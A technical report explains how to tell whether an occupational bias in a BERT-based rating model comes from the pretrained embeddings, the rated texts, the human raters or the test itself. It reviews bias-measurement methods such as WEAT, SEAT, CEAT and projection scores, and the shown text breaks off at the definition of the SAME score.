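# Social bias in BERT embeddings and in human ratings: how to tell which one a model has learned

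## How a BERT-based model comes to rate an occupation

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns a piece of text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that other programs can use. Many teams have built rating models on BERT by gathering texts, asking readers to score them, and training a small extra model to predict the scores from the embeddings. Such a model may score a text about one occupation lower than an otherwise identical text about another. The cause may lie in BERT, the texts, the readers, or the way the model was tested. The remedy depends on the cause, since recruiting new readers would not fix a fault in BERT.

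Suppose a company trains a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how responsible the person in a short text seems, where "responsible" means conscientious rather than "to blame". The model gives a text about a nurse 0.70, but gives the same text 0.45 when "nurse" is replaced with "lawyer". This difference of 0.25 is the occupation gap, the change in a rating when only the occupation named in the text changes. This example is invented, and there appears to be no published study with exactly this result, but the concern is an old one. Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, asked what a developer should do if the most accurate of five film-review classifiers also tended to score "The main character is a man" as more positive than the same sentence about a woman.

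BERT is old by the standards of its field. It is an encoder, a network that turns text into embeddings and does not write text itself. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes encoders as having generally lost popularity to text generators, but Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, notes that BERT models are still the most widely used language-processing models by the download statistics of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One reason is that an organisation with sensitive data, such as a public defender's office, can run a small model on its own machines. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman analysed a snapshot from July 9, 2026, in which the leading model had 255 million downloads in 30 days. Hugging Face lists that model as a BERT type. A download here is a request for a file, so the figure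 is weak evidence of how often anyone runs the model. Legal researchers also use BERT. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) models court case outcomes to support oversight of the courts, and the BERT embedding of the text has by far the largest measured influence on the model's predictions.

### Pretraining and contextual embeddings

Pretraining is the first training of the encoder, on large amounts of unlabelled text, and for BERT it consists mostly of predicting missing words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picked 15% of the tokens at random for the network to predict from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and left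 the other 10% unchanged. Training adjusted the network's internal numbers, 110 million of them in the smaller version of BERT, to give the right token a higher probability. They also trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

This process uses no human labels, and the network can learn an opinion of lawyers that nobody wrote down. For example, if novels put lawyers more often than librarians in the blank of "The ___ shredded the documents before the trial," the network's predictions improve once its parameters reflect that pattern.

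Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, which describes one version of the model, lists "lawyer" as the most probable completion of "The man worked as a ___", at 4.8%. For "The woman worked as a ___", the most probable completion is "nurse", at 16.9%, and "lawyer" is not in the top five. Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*, part of a course for developers, reports similar results for another version and notes that the training text was apparently neutral. So BERT associates "lawyer" with gender before any reader has rated a text. These tests don't show whether it also associates the word with irresponsibility. Both documents warn that the bias will carry over into fine-tuned versions, but neither includes an experiment that shows this.

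BERT represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version. Each layer updates the list using information from all the other tokens in the text. The final list, 768 numbers per token, is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the sentence the word appears in. For example, "lawyer" has one embedding in "The lawyer lied to the court" and a different one in "The lawyer worked all night for free".

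Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two lists of numbers u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squares. The result runs from −1 to 1. With only two numbers per embedding the sum fits on one line. Let "lawyer" be (3, 4), "careless" (4, 3) and "conscientious" (4, −3), each with length 5. The cosine of "lawyer" and "careless" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and that of "lawyer" and "conscientious" is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. In this toy model "lawyer" lies much closer to "careless". An association score condenses such comparisons into one number. With real embeddings the reading is less simple, because of anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions whatever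 the words mean.

### From embeddings to a rating

A text of 200 tokens has 200 embeddings, but a rating is one number. The first step is pooling, which reduces the embeddings to a single list h. One common method keeps only the embedding of the special classification token at the start of every BERT input. The other, mean pooling, averages the embeddings of all the tokens. Changing one occupation word affects this average through more than the word's own embedding, because the other 199 embeddings also contain information from that word and each shifts a little.

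The rating head is the small model on top of the encoder that turns h into a rating. In its simplest form it computes

rating = hW + b

where W is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose that the nurse text pools to h = (4, 4) and the lawyer text to h = (2, 5), and that training has produced W = (0.10, −0.05) and b = 0.5. The nurse text gets 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.5 = 0.70. The lawyer text gets 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.45.

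Subtracting one rating from the other removes b and leaves

occupation gap = (h for lawyer − h for nurse) W

which here is (−2, 1) times (0.10, −0.05), or −0.25. Much of the difficulty in tracing a bias follows from this line. A gap needs a difference between the two pooled embeddings, and it also needs weights that respond to that difference. With W = (0.05, 0.10) the same two texts would get equal ratings. Nor does a high cosine similarity rule a gap out: the two toy vectors have a cosine of 0.92 and still come out a quarter of the scale apart.

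Whether the readers' ratings affect the embeddings depends on how the model is trained. With a frozen encoder, developers leave BERT's numbers as they are and train only the head, so the ratings can change W and b but not h. *The blame game* (2023) uses a similar design. It feeds BERT embeddings of social media posts to a logistic regression, a small head that outputs a probability, to predict whom the audience will blame. In fine-tuning, developers train the encoder further on a smaller, usually labelled, dataset. Devlin and colleagues recommended adjusting all of BERT's numbers along with the head, in which case the ratings also change h. After fine-tuning, a difference between the lawyer and nurse embeddings may come from pretraining or from the ratings, and it is impossible to tell which from the finished model alone.

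### A real system: SuspectGuilt

Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020) built a model of this type in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*. They collected 474,000 crime stories from local American news sites and kept those of at most 300 words that contained at least four of five word stems such as "alleg" and "arrest". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read five stories each. For each story, they used a slider from 0 (very unlikely) to 1 (very likely) to rate how likely the main suspect was to be guilty, and a second slider to rate how strongly the story's author seemed to believe in the suspect's guilt. They also highlighted the words that had influenced them. The resulting SuspectGuilt corpus contains 1,821 stories, each with ratings from at least five readers before a few "doesn't apply" answers were excluded.

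The model is the formula above, with hW + b as its head. It is trained to predict a story's average rating, and training adjusts the head and all of BERT together to minimize the squared error. For the readers' own view of guilt, always predicting the average rating gives a mean squared error of 0.0119. BERT with the classification token alone did no better, at 0.0121. Mean pooling reduced the error to 0.0106, and the best version reached 0.0095 after extra pretraining on about 470,000 unlabelled crime stories and extra training on the highlighted words. On the slider's scale, the typical error fell from about 0.11 to just under 0.10. The improvement is real but modest, and a model with errors of this size could treat one occupation badly without visibly affecting its overall accuracy, especially if the occupation is rare in the data.

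Kreiss and colleagues measured how much each word influenced the predictions of models that had not been trained on readers' highlights. They found almost no correlation (0.07) between a word's influence and the share of its occurrences that readers had highlighted. Their method is approximate, as they acknowledge, and they did not test for occupational bias. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because a model can come close to readers' scores while relying on different words, and an occupation could be one of them.

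*Dead or Murdered?* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022), an Italian study, is closer to the lawyer example. In it, 240 people recruited through universities rated 400 sentences from news reports about the killing of women. The ratings covered how far a sentence focused on the murderer, the victim or something else, what it presented as the cause, and whom it blamed. A fine-tuned BERT model predicted the averaged scores better than simpler models did. In that study, "responsible" means "to blame", the sense that the running example excludes.

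### Where the association can enter

The lawyer gap has five possible sources: the pretraining text, the texts that readers rated, the readers' judgments, the training of the head, and the probe (the test that revealed the gap).

Bias in BERT's embeddings is usually blamed on the pretraining text, which consists of Wikipedia articles and 11,038 unpublished books. People wrote that text, so a bias that comes from the embeddings may well have come from people years earlier, though not from the readers who gave the ratings. Technical settings in pretraining can also strengthen or weaken what the network learns from the text. In Google Research's *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, pretraining BERT and a related model, ALBERT, with a higher rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) significantly reduced gendered correlations, and the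 reduction persisted after fine-tuning. SuspectGuilt adds a further complication because its extra round of pretraining used unlabelled stories from the same news site as the rated ones.

The rated texts can create a gap between occupations even if every reader is fair. Suppose that lawyers appear in a crime corpus mainly as people who stole from their clients. Readers who rate those lawyers as irresponsible are judging their conduct, and would rate a dentist who did the same thing just as low. But the word "lawyer" then predicts a low rating, so a model can reduce its training error by using it. In a corpus of 1,821 stories, a handful of cases could be enough to cause this.

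Or the readers may be prejudiced against lawyers, and give the same conduct a lower score when a lawyer did it. Averaging over five readers evens out individual quirks, but it leaves a prejudice that most of them share. Rescaling does not remove such a prejudice either. In the Italian study, men put more blame on the murderer than women did, 2.75 against 2.07 on a scale that ends at 5. Minnema and colleagues converted each reader's scores to distances from that reader's own average, which removes a general tendency to score high or low. A dislike of lawyers would remain, because it changes how a reader scores one text relative to another.

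Chance also affects the head's training. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times from different random starts and kept the best run. Two runs on the same ratings can end with different weights and therefore, by the formula above, different gaps. One trained model that marks lawyers down is weak evidence about either BERT or the readers until the gap reappears in other runs.

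The remaining possible source is the probe. The readers may have taken "responsible" to mean "to blame", while the tester took it to mean "conscientious". The test sentences may be unlike anything in the training data, or a cosine may be high for reasons unrelated to lawyers. In these cases there may be no bias to trace.

The link between "lawyer" and a low score can cause harm only when people use the model's ratings. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023) used the best model from the Italian study to label 7,754 further sentences, about 19 for each of the 400 that people had rated. This is a sensible way to save labour, and nothing suggests that those labels carry an occupational bias. But if the lawyer model were used in the same way, and its gap in scores came from BERT, its labels would be mistaken for the opinions of readers, and the next model would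 learn from them.

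## Choosing the words and sentences to test

"The model thinks lawyers are not responsible" is too vague to test. It could mean that lawyers are not to blame for some event, are not in charge of something, or are unreliable. A model could score lawyers low on one meaning and high on another, so the tester has to settle the meaning before choosing any words.

### What "responsible" means

Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, studies how people explain events and whom they hold to account for them. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use it to separate cause, responsibility and blame. A person can help cause an event without being responsible for it, for example if someone else forced them to act. Responsibility is how accountable the person is. Blame is moral criticism, which a good excuse can remove without removing responsibility.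 Suppose a lawyer files a document a day late because the court published the wrong deadline, and the client loses the case. Readers might still hold the lawyer responsible for not checking the deadline, but blame the lawyer very little.

Yu and colleagues list five things that affect judgments of responsibility and blame: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, knew or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Their test asks about responsibility and blame separately, each with four possible answers from "no" to "high". A single slider labelled "responsible" would mix the two.

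Being in charge is closest to the duty in that list. "The lawyer is responsible for the estate" can be true before anything has gone wrong. Conscientiousness is a trait that people infer from conduct on many occasions, so questions about one event do not measure it well. The meanings can even lead to opposite ratings. A reader who holds the lawyer responsible for the missed deadline has a reason to think the lawyer less responsible as a person. If half the readers take the word one way and half the other, their average rating is a poor measure of either meaning.

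The running example is about character, so the claim to test is that the model rates a person as less conscientious when a sentence calls them a lawyer than when an otherwise identical sentence gives them a comparable occupation. The matching claim about the encoder is that, in the same sentence, it associates "lawyer" with words such as "careless" more strongly than it associates comparable occupations with those words. Either claim could be true without the other, and both could be false.

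### Negation and opposites

The original BERT handles "not" badly, so comparing the probabilities it gives to "The lawyer is responsible" and "The lawyer is not responsible" is an unreliable test. Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false ending for simple sentences such as "A robin is a ___". For both sizes of BERT, the true ending got the higher probability in 100% of these sentences, but in 0% when "not" was added, because BERT still gave higher probabilities to words like "bird".

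BERT did much better on more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The smaller BERT favoured the true ending in 87.5% of the negated sentences of this type, and the larger in 100%. Ettinger thinks BERT probably did better because such statements are more common in the training text. The test sets were small, and it is hard to predict how BERT would treat a negated sentence about a lawyer. Fine-tuning on ratings may also teach a model to use "not". The rating model and the BERT model it was built on would then respond differently to the same sentence for a reason unrelated to lawyers.

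Replacing "not responsible" with "irresponsible" avoids the negation but creates another problem. BERT learns about words from their contexts, and opposites fit many of the same contexts. When Ettinger gave the larger BERT model "Most smokers find that quitting is very ___", its two most probable words were "difficult" and "easy". Ettinger did not compare the embeddings of opposites, but BERT computes its predictions from embeddings, so words that fit the same blanks will tend to have similar ones. If "responsible" and "irresponsible" have similar embeddings, "lawyer" will have nearly the same cosine similarity to both, and noise could easily be larger than the difference.

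A better test uses several words for each end of the scale and avoids pairs that differ only by a prefix. "Thorough" and "sloppy" have opposite meanings, but people also usually use them in different contexts, which makes their embeddings easier to separate.

### Trait words

Researchers call the words that define a pole "seed words". *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had taken lists from earlier bias research, which is convenient but risky. One published list of unpleasant words includes "divorce" and "jail". Lawyers deal with both in their work, so a test using that list could score "lawyer" as unpleasant even if nobody had ever written anything negative about lawyers. "Negligent", "reckless" and "liable" are unsuitable for the same reason, although they look like natural opposites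 of "responsible".

To see how much the choice of list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close six published lists of "female" words were to a list of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. A researcher would have found no difference between the genres with some lists and a large difference with others. One list contained "nanny" and "socialite", which relate to class and work as well as gender.

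Antoniak and Mimno also generated pairs of word lists at random and tested how well a single direction in the embeddings captured the difference between the two lists in a pair. The more similar the lists were, the worse this worked, with a correlation of −0.67. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* rebuilt the experiments without the original code and confirmed most of the results, including the variation between lists of "female" words. The effect of similarity reappeared in Wikipedia and newspaper text but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. Both studies used older embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Antoniak and Mimno expect the problem to extend to contextual embeddings but did not test this.

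The lists should also include only words that describe the trait in the claim. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked American crowd workers for stereotypes about professions, and words typical of the answers include "greedy", "dishonest", "rude" and "sloppy". Only "sloppy" is about conscientiousness. A greedy lawyer may be very thorough, so a list that included "greedy" would measure general dislike.

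### Comparison occupations

The running example compares a lawyer (0.45) with a nurse (0.70), which is a poor comparison on its own. If accountants and architects scored about 0.46, the result would show a bias in favour of nurses and give little reason to look for one against lawyers. Every occupation has its own stereotypes, so the baseline should be the average score of several occupations.

The comparison occupations should have roughly the same status as lawyers, because otherwise the gap may come from income or education. They should also be about as common in the pretraining text, because word frequency alone can change a cosine. Exact matches are rarely available, but a tester can count how often each occupation appears in Wikipedia and drop any that is far rarer than "lawyer".

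Some occupation words are also verbs. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) tested six of them: "engineer", "carpenter", "guide", "mentor", "judge" and "nurse". It compared sentences such as "She is a talented engineer" with sentences such as "She used novel material to engineer the bridge", and measured how often a model found the gender-stereotyped version of a sentence more probable. The score is 0 if the model has no preference and 50 if it prefers the stereotyped version in every pair. The smaller BERT scored 10.4 for the nouns and 12.9 for the verbs. SenseBERT, a version trained to recognise broad categories of word meaning, scored 14.1 for the nouns and −3.7 for the verbs, so the direction of the bias reversed. These results are for gender bias and may not carry over to conscientiousness. But a test that mixed "the judge" with "to judge" would average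 over two meanings. Putting "the" before the occupation prevents this.

Using "the" also avoids having to switch between "a" and "an". "Accountant" needs "an" where "lawyer" needs "a", and Ettinger found that BERT uses this cue very effectively when it predicts the next word. With "the", the two sentences differ only in the occupation, which makes them what researchers call a minimal pair.

### Sentence frames

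Most tests insert the words into a template, a fixed sentence with gaps. Templates are easy to produce and give exact control, but small changes in wording can greatly affect the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded published templates while keeping the meaning about the same, and tested them on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more text. In a test for gender bias in rating sentiment, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine of the 13 changed from a significant bias in favour of men to no significant bias, and one reversed the direction of the bias.

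Their results for the pretrained model are more extreme. They measured the percentage of traits that RoBERTa associated more with men than with women. The last column below is a difference calculated for this report.

| Template | Positive traits (%) | Negative traits (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.74 | 21.10 | 0.64 |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.52 | 70.96 | −4.44 |
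| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09 | 2.74 | 3.35 |

Changing "is" to "was" turned a model that seemed to associate most positive traits with women into one that seemed to associate them with men. But the negative traits shifted in almost the same way, so although the figures for positive traits span 60 points, the difference between positive and negative traits spans only about 8. This is why it helps to score "lawyer" against both poles in the same sentence, since much of the effect of the wording cancels out. The remaining effect was still enough here to change the sign of the difference.

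*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models and more varied rewordings. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested templates such as "This is the ___", which are supposed to have no content of their own. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions, measured the gender bias of each set in BERT with 11 templates, and checked whether the templates ranked the sets in the same order. When they used the embedding of the classification token, the correlation between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" was −0.07, although the two templates contain the same words. When they used the embedding of the inserted word, that correlation rose to 0.47, and the correlation between "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" rose from 0.55 to 0.97. The word's own embedding is therefore the safer choice, but even with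 it, some pairs of templates had correlations near zero.

The alternative is to take real texts from the rated corpus and swap the occupation. These resemble the model's training texts, which matters because a rating model may behave oddly on a five-word sentence. But real texts are full of clues to the original occupation. A low score for "The dentist cross-examined the witness" might reflect only how strange the sentence is. A sensible compromise is to write plain sentences about things that people in any occupation do, and to add swapped real texts where the swap makes sense.

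### Stereotypes written by crowd workers

A tester could avoid this work by using a published test. The best known for BERT are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes StereoSet as widely used, and *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both tests.

Nadeem and colleagues built StereoSet because they found templates too artificial. They gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a term, such as a profession, and asked for a stereotype, an "anti-stereotype" and an unrelated statement. Five other workers then labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 83% of items on which at least three agreed. StereoSet has 16,995 items about 321 terms, 120 of them professions. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of items in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype, so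 the ideal score is 50. The smaller BERT scored 57 on the fill-in-the-blank items about professions in the main test set.

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write 2,000 pairs of sentences that differ in the group named, and kept 1,508 after other workers checked them. BERT favoured the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5% of all pairs and in 59.9% of the 172 about "socioeconomic status/occupation". That category is of limited use for the lawyer question because some of its pairs are about wealth rather than occupation, such as one about people who live in trailer parks and people who live in mansions.

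Both tests measure how far a model agrees with what American crowd workers regard as a stereotype. This makes it especially hard to separate BERT's bias from the readers' bias, because the readers in the SuspectGuilt study also came from Mechanical Turk. A model trained on such readers' ratings may score high on StereoSet because it learned the stereotypes from people much like those who wrote the test.

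Many of the items are also faulty. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, listed common faults and checked random samples of 100 items from each dataset. They estimate that only 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items, none of its items with a follow-up sentence, and 3% of CrowS-Pairs items are free of these faults. One CrowS-Pairs item swaps "lawyers" for "black people", which compares an occupation with a race. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* gives the example of an item about researchers that contrasts a woman who raises ethical issues at her company with a man who finds whatever he is paid to find. The gender, the conduct and most of the words change at once, so a preference for either sentence would be impossible to interpret.

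These estimates differ widely from those of Nangia and colleagues, whose workers judged 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of one from StereoSet to be valid. The workers checked whether each pair contained a stereotype and whether its two sentences differed minimally, whereas Blodgett and colleagues used a much longer list of faults that includes spelling mistakes. A pair with a typing error may still be informative, but many of the faults are serious, and the tests are a weak basis for a conclusion about any one occupation.

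One of their criticisms applies to the lawyer test. StereoSet usually keeps the group fixed and changes the trait, as in "The mother was caring / mean". A model may score "caring" higher simply because it scores kind words higher, so the item cannot show whether the model associates caring more with mothers than with fathers. Similarly, a tester learns little from comparing "The lawyer was thorough" with "The lawyer was sloppy" without making the same comparison for an architect.

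### A test set for the lawyer example

The following set applies these points. It is a proposal, and nobody has validated it.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Occupation under test | lawyer |
| Comparison occupations | accountant, architect, journalist, surgeon |
| Reported separately | nurse |
| Conscientious words | conscientious, thorough, dependable, hardworking, punctual |
| Careless words | careless, sloppy, lazy, forgetful, erratic |
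| Frame 1 | The [occupation] returned the call on Thursday (and was [trait]). |
| Frame 2 | The [occupation] has worked in this town for ten years (and is [trait]). |
| Frame 3 | When we arrived, the [occupation] was on the phone (and seemed [trait]). |
| Frame 4 | According to a colleague, the [occupation] started the job in March (and is usually [trait]). |

"Nurse" stays in the set because the original complaint mentioned it, but it is not part of the baseline because BERT associates it strongly with women. The frames contain no gendered pronouns, and they vary in tense and in where the occupation appears. Before using the set, the tester should check that the trait words in one list are about as common as those in the other, and see which of them BERT splits into pieces. For split words, Nadeem and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the pieces.

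Without the part in round brackets, the set gives 24 neutral sentences for the rating model, and readers can rate the same sentences. They are neutral because prejudice would have little effect on the rating of a sentence that already calls the lawyer sloppy. Including the trait words gives 240 sentences for the pretrained encoder. In each frame, the tester subtracts the average result for the four comparison occupations from the result for "lawyer".

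The tester should report all four differences and repeat the encoder test with each trait word left out in turn. If one word or frame produces the whole effect, the finding applies only to that word or frame. Agreement between the frames is only modest evidence. If each frame were as likely to favour lawyers as to disfavour them, and the frames were independent, all four would still disfavour lawyers one time in 16. A tester who needs a firmer answer should write more frames before looking at the results.

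## Measuring the association in the pretrained model

Once the words and sentences are ready, the tester can measure the encoder as its developers released it. Readers' ratings have not affected the model yet, so any association between "lawyer" and carelessness must come from pretraining or from the measurement itself. The older methods compare embeddings by cosine similarity, while a later method uses the probabilities BERT gives to words that could fill a blank. Testers should run both kinds of test because their results can differ.

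### The association score

Let A be the list of conscientious words, B the list of careless words, and w the embedding of an occupation. The association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A negative score means the occupation is closer to the careless words. In the toy example with two numbers per embedding, "lawyer" had a cosine of 0 with "conscientious" and 0.96 with "careless", so its score is −0.96 if each list contains just one of these words. Scores from real encoders are usually much closer to zero.

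The occupation and the trait word each need a sentence, because BERT's embeddings depend on context. For the occupation, the tester can run "The lawyer returned the call on Thursday" through the encoder and take the final-layer embedding of "lawyer". For the trait, the tester can run "The ___ returned the call on Thursday and was careless", with the occupation left blank, and take the embedding of "careless". If both words were in the same sentence, each embedding would contain information from the other word, and this would partly determine the cosine between them. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) used blanks this way when they applied a cosine test to BERT in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*.

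Each list needs several words because a single pair can mislead. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured whether nine embedding models placed occupations closer to "woman" than to "man", and closer to "girl" than to "boy". In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman" but also closer to "girl" than to "boy". Two testers who each used a different one of these pairs would have reported opposite gender associations for "lawyer".

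### WEAT: comparing groups of occupations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. It compares the scores of two groups of words, X and Y. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, give its effect size as

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

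When the groups are equally large, d runs from −2 to 2. A permutation test then estimates how likely a difference this large would be by chance. The tester pools the words and splits them into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, which gives 12,870 splits for two groups of eight words. The p-value is the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

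Suppose that five occupations have the following scores, which are invented.

| Occupation | Association score |
|---|---|
| lawyer | −0.02 |
| banker | −0.01 |
| engineer | 0.00 |
| nurse | +0.01 |
| teacher | +0.02 |

"Lawyer" has a negative score, and the lowest of the five. The other four average 0.005, so "lawyer" is 0.025 below them. Dividing by the standard deviation of all five scores, 0.014, gives an effect size of about −1.8, which looks large. But with one word in X and four in Y there are only five possible splits, one for each word that could stand alone. If the order of the scores were random, "lawyer" would come last one time in five, so p = 0.2. (WEAT's published formula counts only splits that exceed the observed one. It would give an impossible p of 0 here, so the observed split has to count too.)

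This limit also applies to the test set proposed above. With "lawyer" and only four comparison occupations, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.2, however strong BERT's association is. More sentence frames would make each score more precise but would not lower this minimum, because the number of splits depends on the number of occupations. To reach p = 0.05, "lawyer" would have to score lowest in a set with at least 19 other occupations.

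The effect size doesn't measure how strong an association is. If every score in the table were ten times as large, d would still be −1.8. The effect size can also be zero when associations exist. If X and Y each contained one occupation at −0.02 and one at +0.02, their averages would match and d would be 0. Schröder and colleagues conclude that a high effect size with a low p-value is evidence of a stereotype, but that a low effect size means little.

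### Small samples and hidden variation

Averaging also hides how much the individual cosines vary. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) simulated 16 words with no bias by drawing all their similarities to two lists of attributes from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They then examined a split of the words into two groups that happened to give an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. In the raw data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one list of attributes and from −0.03 to 0.009 for the other. So the large effect size came from differences that were small compared with the spread of the individual similarities, and for one list the difference may have been zero.

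Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also report that about 38% of 10,000 bias-free samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. This is hard to reconcile with the simulation they describe, because independent draws with eight words in each group should produce such a value in fewer than one sample in 100. That figure is best left aside, but their point about variation does not depend on it.

Their alternative is a Bayesian model that treats every cosine as a data point. It estimates an average for each word and an average across words together, with a range of plausible values for each. They also added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of neutral words about people. The words closest to "priest" came from the neutral list about people, not from any stereotype list. For the short lists that earlier studies had used for religion, gender and race, the ranges were fairly wide and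 usually gave no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. These results are for older, non-contextual embeddings.

The control lists are easy to add to the lawyer test. If "lawyer" is as close to "tall" and "left-handed" as to "careless", its cosine similarity with "careless" may reflect only that all these words describe people.

### SEAT and CEAT: adding sentences

WEAT was designed for single words, but encoders such as BERT process sentences. In 2019 May and colleagues adapted it as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into simple templates such as "This is a ___" and compares the embeddings of the whole sentences. The results on BERT were inconsistent, and May and colleagues warned that the test cannot show that a model is free of bias. Delobelle and colleagues' work on templates suggests that the embedding of the inserted word is a safer choice than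 an embedding of the whole sentence.

SEAT still depends on a few artificial sentences. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), by Guo and Caliskan, replaces them with many sentences that people wrote. It repeatedly draws a random sentence for each word, calculates a WEAT effect size for each draw, and combines the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between draws. The tester can see from the distribution of effect sizes whether the association appears in most contexts or only in some.

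Because CEAT uses natural sentences, it measures a word's typical contexts together with the word itself. Real sentences about lawyers, for example, mention trials and crimes. This makes CEAT useful for predicting how a rating model will treat real texts, but less useful for finding out whether the word alone makes a difference.

A tester has good reason to use both templates and natural sentences, because it isn't obvious which gives the better measurement. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, compared the two in six combinations of language and encoder. Using nearly 6,000 nouns for things in each of Spanish and French, they looked for the direction in the embeddings that separates grammatically masculine nouns from feminine ones. Their main metric favors a direction if removing it closes the gap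 between masculine and feminine nouns for things but leaves the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz". They conclude that templates give the cleanest direction, but without the extra weighting they tried, natural sentences from Wikipedia scored higher on that metric in three of the six combinations.

### Projection on a direction

The tester can reduce the two lists of trait words to one direction, from careless to conscientious, and measure how far an occupation lies along it, instead of comparing the occupation with each word separately. The rating head does something similar, since its weights W are also a direction in embedding space.

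Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method for gender in 2016. They subtracted the embeddings of paired words, such as "he" and "she", and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Their "Direct Bias" score is the average absolute cosine between supposedly neutral words and this direction. Because the score ignores sign, it could not distinguish an association with carelessness from one with conscientiousness in the lawyer test.

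The principal component can also be the wrong direction. Schröder and colleagues constructed a case in which the words within each list differ more from each other than the two lists do. If "punctual" and "thorough" were far apart, and so were "forgetful" and "sloppy", the principal component could run from punctuality to thoroughness. An occupation could then get the highest possible score even if it were equally close to both lists.

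In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different change, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which multiplies the occupation's embedding by a direction of length 1 without dividing by the embedding's length. They argued that the cosine discards information contained in the length. Schröder and colleagues reply that it is unclear how much this information affects fairness in practice, and that dividing by length gives every word the same weight in an average. But RIPA has an advantage for a rating model because the model's head also multiplies without dividing by length.

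#### The moral direction

The best-known application of this idea to BERT concerns right and wrong. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put 54 verbs, from "murder" to "smile", into questions such as "Should I lie?" and took the first principal component of the embeddings, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. They called this component the moral direction and used it to score phrases from −1 to 1. They then asked people 117 yes-or-no questions about actions and compared the share of yes answers with the scores. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants.

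This is strong evidence that a direction in the embeddings can track human judgments even when it was calculated without them. But some individual scores were far off. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants' answers came to 0.8 on the same scale. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, against 0.9. Some of the correlation probably comes from easy contrasts, such as the one between greeting a friend and killing people. A difference between lawyers and architects would be much subtler. The correlation also depended on the verbs, and ranged from none to moderate when they were chosen randomly.

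Separating pretraining from human ratings is also harder because Schramowski and colleagues used SBERT, a version of BERT with additional training for comparing sentences. That training used pairs of sentences that people had labelled for whether one follows from the other. The labels were not about morality, but the moral direction is still not purely a product of pretraining.

#### SAME: a score that is comparable between encoders

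Schröder and colleagues proposed a score called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). It scales each trait word's embedding to length 1, averages each list, and takes the cosine between the occupation and the difference of the two averages:

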